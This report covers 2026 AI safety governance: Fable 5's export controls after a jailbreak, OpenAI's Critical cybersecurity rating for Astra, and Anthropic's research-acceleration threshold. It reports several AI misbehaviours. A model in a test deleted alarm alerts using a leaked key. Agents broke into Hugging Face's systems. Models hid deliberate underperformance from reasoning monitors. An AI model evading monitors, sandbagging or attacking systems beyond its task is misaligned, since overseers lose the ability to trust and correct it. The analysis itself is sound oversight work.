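On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the general release of Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners. If someone asked Fable 5 for help with hacking or certain biology questions, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead.

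Anthropic had said in April that it was working towards this kind of release. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards. Because filters make mistakes, Anthropic set them to allow only requests that looked clearly safe, which meant blocking many that were probably harmless. It called this the safety margin.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. The order, sent in a private letter, required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national used either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

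The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the companies in Project Glasswing. They had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government believed the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos.

Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

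Anthropic later ran the Amazon researchers' requests on other models. It said that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If so, the outputs in the report were not evidence that Fable 5 had exposed abilities unique to Mythos. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had only reached the safety margin. However, a jailbreak might unlock more than its discoverers tried. Anthropic also made these comparisons itself, while it was trying to get the order lifted.

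The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first of these.

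Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter to the company that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

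### Whether the warning led to the order

These accounts identify Amazon's report as the trigger for the export controls and do not show that Anthropic's April warning caused them. The warning probably mattered indirectly, because officials had reason to fear a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's abilities only if they believed those abilities were dangerous. Anthropic had publicly said they were, and the UK institute had confirmed part of that claim. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) adds that Amazon's report is said to have made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

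Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may also have influenced the Commerce Department's decision. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a failed contract negotiation, and Anthropic was suing over the label. None of these accounts shows that the dispute affected the decision. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, which suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general as well as about Anthropic. OpenAI complied, but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

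In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order also created a new kind of risk for developers that warn about their own models. Before June, such a warning mainly risked the company's reputation and sales. Anthropic then had to withdraw a commercial product because of a reported flaw in the product's safeguards, and the company's own description of the underlying model had made that flaw sound more serious. Other developers could conclude that they should test their safeguards more thoroughly before a release or describe their models in milder terms.

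Anthropic has made selective access permanent. On 6 October 2026 it opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Those accepted have fewer of their requests blocked. The original Glasswing members are moving to a level called Specialized Access.

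## OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings move from High to Critical, 2026

OpenAI had two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, whereas Anthropic had none when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. On 5 February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. On 1 September it determined that GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, was Critical, and it began releasing that model two days later.

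### What the two ratings mean

OpenAI set the definitions in April 2025 and used the same wording for Astra. A zero-day is a software flaw that the developers do not yet know about, and a hardened target is a system with strong defences.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction |
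| The danger | Far more attacks of the kinds that already happen | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Add safeguards during development, even if it plans no release, and halt development until it has specified standards for them |

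A High rating mainly affects the product, but a Critical rating also affects the research that produces it, because a model with Critical skills could do serious damage from inside the company's own computers if an employee misused it or it acted without authorisation. OpenAI warned in 2025 that even a model rated High could undermine the company's control of every other risk if it could get around monitoring and sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers run models).

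OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI gave advance notice of the High rating, as it had in biology. In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said the model was below High in cybersecurity but it expected later models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

GPT-5.3-Codex followed less than three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful in a post on X, where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). A reader of the post would have thought OpenAI had determined that the model reached High, when it had declared this only as a precaution.

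OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill and gave each test a "canary threshold", a pass mark that serves as an early signal. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

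- On professional-level hacking puzzles, it matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit flaws in real web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On OpenAI's cyber range, a set of 15 simulated networks, it completed 12 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

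OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High on consistency, the skill CVE-Bench measures. The company ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between 90% and 87% is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The cyber range gives better evidence of progress, though it is also noisy. GPT-5.3-Codex solved five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, but the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already solved two of those five.

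OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in its CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and adapt a long attack. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the High rating a "conservative deployment posture", and the results support that description.

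In a test scenario about avoiding detection, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, and the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key left in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model kept trying similar methods without success. OpenAI counted the episode as a sign of skill because a real attacker might do the same. The episode also showed that a model might attack the systems around a test to get a better result.

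The rating changed little for most users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and sent some risky traffic to a weaker model. Anyone who logged in could still use the advanced hacking abilities by default, but frequent users of those abilities had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

### The August pause

OpenAI's next major model family, GPT-5.6, stayed at High. OpenAI explained that the family's two strongest models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

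On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, but published no scores. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

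OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

This fell short of the full halt that the framework seems to describe. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and its published framework had a safeguards standard for High but none for Critical. On 7 August it had said only that it could not rule out Critical, so it could argue that the promise did not yet apply. It could also argue that the new requirements were the missing standard. Both arguments are defensible, but OpenAI was writing the standard in the same week that it needed one. Frameworks were supposed to prevent this by giving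 companies a reason to prepare early.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra.

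OpenAI said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages staff, who must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

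It is less clear how much of this slowdown the Astra declaration caused. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. In August it gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. The declaration led to the stricter controls on Astra, which stopped work that did not meet them, but the pause in reinforcement learning might well have happened anyway.

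### From doubt to determination

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September, 25 days after its first statement, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company said it had gathered more evidence and run more tests since the first statement.

The automated tests alone would not have justified the change. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. But Astra had probably seen some of these flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the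 previous family, and during the test it discovered and used two zero-days.

The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work.

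One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and could run commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. Astra did so in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system.

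These tests avoid the main problem with the biology ratings, which is their reliance on proxy tasks. A developer can ask a model to attack a real browser on an isolated computer, then report the flaws to the browser's maintainers. A working exploit shows that the model has the ability, so "cannot rule out" would be too weak a description.

The evidence may not meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's description of Astra follows the first, which concerns zero-day exploits in "many" hardened, critical systems, but the company describes one browser and one operating system from its expert-led tests. The browser attack might also count under the second condition, new kinds of attack on hardened targets, but OpenAI does not argue this. Irregular's results, which OpenAI also published, are mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges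 based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It also completed 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none in February. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges.

OpenAI reports both sets of results without explaining why they differ. Its experts may have given Astra more time or run more copies of it, or the two companies may define "hardened" differently. A strict reader could have left Astra at "cannot rule out", but OpenAI chose the more serious rating. It was more lenient with o3 in biology.

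The determination also added little to OpenAI's burden. The framework already requires extra safeguards during development for a model that the company forecasts will reach Critical, so most of the burden had begun on 7 August. OpenAI announced the determination in the same post in which it said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so there was no period in which it had publicly called a model Critical but not yet cleared it.

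### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI mainly argues that defenders need these abilities too, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. It also says it wants the benefits of AI to be widely available, and that it had reduced the risk enough. A Critical model might cause harm at a user's request or by acting on its own, so the company prepared for both.

OpenAI withheld the most dangerous functions from ordinary users to limit misuse. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released model would help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but would not create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak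 attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These prompts were deliberately difficult, and separate filters around the model add protection. Still, if an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding with each prompt, ten prompts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also depends on noticing people who keep trying.

OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers to guard against unauthorised action. The system reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that false alarms could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted this risk in order to release the model safely.

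Critics had already objected to OpenAI's standard for safeguards, which is that they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that this wording is almost meaningless, because anyone would want risk to be sufficiently reduced at any level of danger. The criticism was about High, but OpenAI used the same phrase to clear Astra. It published many test results but did not state what figure would have led it to delay the release further, so outsiders could not check the decision against a rule.

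### How well Astra stays within limits

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Its evidence included a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI planted weak points in the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried to reach the weak points in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

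However, the same system card contains evidence that Astra can hide what it is doing. OpenAI told models to deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads their written reasoning. The monitor caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. Because OpenAI had instructed the models to hide, the experiment does not show that Astra tends to do so on its own. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack on the planted weak points.

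This weakness makes OpenAI's judgement that Astra is below Critical in biology less reliable than its Critical rating in cybersecurity. The biology judgement depends partly on low scores, which a model can get by failing tests on purpose, whereas a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before the release and found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, according to OpenAI's system card. Astra followed the institute's rules about its written reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also do much more thinking without writing it down. On mathematics problems that Astra had to answer without written reasoning, the institute estimated its time horizon (the length of problem it gets right half the time) at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some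 of the problems in training. The institute did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and it did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

Astra's perfect result on the planted weak points also has limits as evidence. OpenAI had worked hard to prevent the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut without learning to respect limits in general. On 9 September the company added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

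### A warning that followed an attack

OpenAI published its first statement about Astra 27 days before it began releasing the model. This was better than the earlier cases of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers announced their findings on the day of release. The warning also led OpenAI to stop some of its own research and pay for the monitoring. But outsiders could not do much with the notice, because the August statement contained no test results and OpenAI published the detailed evidence only when it released the model.

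The Critical rating came too late to serve as a warning about what OpenAI's models could do. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had said that any model might be Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, so the break-in involved only models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, the level at which hacking skill requires special protection during development.

Part of the explanation is that the thresholds measure skill, while the break-in also depended on what the agents chose to do and on how well OpenAI had contained them. The company had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor all work in which models used tools. OpenAI later said that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in, which implies that customers' use of the models was better protected than the company's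 own experiments.

The break-in probably made OpenAI's response to Astra stronger. The company was already rebuilding its research systems when the results came in, and its staff had just seen what could happen, so the response does not show how OpenAI would have reacted to the test results alone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but two weeks later it made the determination under the old definitions.

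### GPT-6.2 and the top of the scale

On 17 November OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which said that both were Critical in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI called them the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity tasks. Only Astra, the stronger model, also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Eleven weeks earlier, the Critical rating had applied only to OpenAI's best model, and it now also applied to a less capable one.

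OpenAI wrote that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet", the same phrase it had used for the first Astra. But it reported that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks during development. It responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz says only partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and in some experiments it was better at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning.

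Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with reporting the jailbreak problem plainly, but objected mainly to the monitoring. He saw no plan to stop OpenAI's models from getting better at hiding their reasoning, and expected that reading it would soon be of little use in the cases that matter most. He accepted that monitoring both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape "for now". OpenAI's justification for releasing Critical models rests partly on such monitors, so a further decline in their effectiveness would weaken it even if the models' hacking skills stayed the same.

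OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical. The company can report higher scores for a later model that is much better at hacking, but the rating will be the same and will not require new safeguards or another pause.

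## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2026

On 10 November 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for the speed of its own research. It based the declaration on what it expected from future models. The threshold concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that speed comes from AI, whereas the earlier cases concern what a model could do, or help someone do, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer.

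The danger behind the threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, which can then do more of the building. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this worries safety researchers because each new model arrives sooner than the last, so people have less time to check that it is safe before it starts work on the next.

### The February 2026 policy rewrite

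In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. It removed that promise from version 3.0, published in February 2026. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, in which Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

The pause was the promise that could have stopped Anthropic from building a model at all. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls it the only commitment that had ever bound the company, but the 2025 policy also obliged Anthropic to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

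Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company stopping would not make the world safer if the others kept moving fast. According to the blog post, his logic is sound, which makes the change more worrying because nobody had to act in bad faith for the promise to disappear.

Kaplan's argument is strongest for dangers that any developer's product could create. If a competitor is about to release a model with the same hacking skills, a pause by Anthropic protects people only briefly. The argument is weaker for research that speeds itself up, because part of that danger arises inside the company doing the research, and the company could remove that part by pausing.

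The rewritten policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

### Two routes to the threshold

According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic's March 2025 policy already required new security protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI development too much.

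Under the 2026 policy, one of the two ways a model can meet the threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is a much higher bar than replacing one junior colleague.

The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate. Zinner sets out the conditions:

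- Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A doubling that came from more staff or more computing power would not count.
- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

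Suppose Anthropic scores its models on an index of general ability, and the scores normally rise by 15 points a year. The threshold pace would then be 30 points a year. Anthropic would not meet the threshold if it reached that pace only by hiring twice as many people.

The second route covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so a forecast can be enough. Test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind the new models is finished, so a company that waited for them would learn of the speedup at about the time the faster research was producing the next model.

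### The first risk report and its staff survey

The new policy also introduced risk reports, which assess the dangers from all of Anthropic's models together. In the first, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

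In May, METR said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's sample size, question wording and limited choice of answers. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A survey of 16 people is a weak basis for a claim about a whole company. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not do their work, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed (at 95% confidence). A larger survey would narrow that range but still measure opinions about the model rather than its effect on research.

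METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had more evidence than the report contained, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. It recommended larger and better-designed surveys, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might show a change earlier.

METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. This proved to be the most important objection, because Anthropic's November determination concerns such a partial speed-up.

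In April, between the report and METR's review, Anthropic had to explain an unusually large jump in ability. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it claimed that the gains had come without significant help from AI. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company called its most direct evidence "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic considered the details of the advance too sensitive to publish but gave outside reviewers more information.

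The same analysis considers whether Anthropic simply used more computing power to train the model. One outside researcher's guess for Mythos was roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend. Anthropic's own computing might still have grown faster than that trend, so the explanation remains possible. Outsiders could not tell from public evidence how much of the jump was due to AI, which is the question the policy's second route depends on.

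### The August report and the figure of 1.97

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, assessing its models as of 15 July, including one it had not released. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

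Because those tests were no longer useful, Anthropic turned to leading indicators, which are internal measurements that might reveal a change of pace before new models appear. It wrote that these pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but believed that AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

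METR also read the private version of the report, which was less reassuring. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

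The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But in the example with a 15-point baseline, 1.97 corresponds to 29.6 points a year, just under the threshold of 30. A reader of the public report could reasonably have imagined an acceleration of 1.3, which would have left months or years of warning. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

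METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed what METR calls the company's "early warning threshold" by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it.

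Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he wrote that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The reports also gave METR a specific claim to check, which is how the gap between the public and private versions was discovered.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff had examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

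METR worked from records and interviews. It did not test the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa reports that it did not ask to. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists what METR saw: test scores for internal models, figures on training and computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

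The main public evidence is the growth of the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for each model. It is Anthropic's version of a public index by Epoch AI. According to *Epoch AI*, a summary page about that group, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

METR plotted each model at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. This matters for models that Anthropic never released, which have no launch date but can already help with research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October, Anthropic completed three such models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

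METR found that since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had recently published a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. An analyst looking only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

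Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It stressed that this estimate was subjective and very uncertain.

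One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI now let them try many more. Another interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

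METR gave the polls very little weight because people had answered them casually. Even an accurate answer would not directly show how much faster the company was progressing. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work on a project 12 times as fast, and the other 40% is waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. The project then takes 45% of its original time, so it is only about 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic's policy states that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity.

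So far, AI had mainly helped people do the research rather than replacing them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

### The redactions

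In return for access, METR gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a conclusion depended on removed material.

Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

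If a certain way of using AI doubles the pace of research, publishing it could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to detect, so there is good reason to withhold some of the evidence. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell why Anthropic removed any given sentence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the report at all. He suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

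The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal. There are some reasons to trust it. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access and free use of their models, and it had publicly criticised Anthropic's previous risk report. Its conclusion also contradicted its own expectation that diminishing returns would prevent a large acceleration.

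### Why the data cannot settle the question

METR's estimate of 1.9 times the 15-point baseline gives a pace of 28.5 points a year, just short of the threshold of 30. The interval runs from 22.5 to 42 points, so the true pace could be well below or far above the threshold. The chance that the true multiple exceeds 2 is about 35% to 55%, depending on how one interprets the lopsided interval.

The real uncertainty is larger than the interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is spread, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, or from 16.5 to 43.5 points a year. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

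The baseline is also uncertain. METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. If the normal pace were 17 points a year rather than 15, the same 28.5 points would represent a speed-up of only about 1.7 times.

METR estimates that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. The current pace of 28.5 points a year is 13.5 points above the baseline, and AI would account for 10.8 of those 13.5 points. That easily satisfies the condition that AI must have caused a substantial part of the change. But it also implies that Anthropic would now be improving by 17.7 points a year without AI's help. If the policy's baseline means the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI, a doubling would require 35.4 points a year, and the company is further from the threshold than the figure of 1.9 suggests.

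The index might also overstate the models' progress, because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work. However, METR noted that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Informed readers therefore disagreed. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The researchers who had leaned the other way were judging the models of July, so they might have agreed with her about October. Anthropic had to decide based on numbers that could support either conclusion, much as it had with Claude Opus 4 in biology.

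### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing its stock-market listing while METR finished its work. Its prospectus, which had to describe the risks of the business, included a passage about the research threshold. Zinner compared the first three versions with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
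|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the past it had failed to recognise an acceleration until afterwards |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

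Between 26 October and 2 November, Anthropic went from describing the crossing of its threshold for AI-accelerated research as hypothetical to saying it had already happened. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, an article mainly about Anthropic's finances, Rijo (2026) noted the new safety text in the first amendment. Eight days later, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" and deleted the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold".

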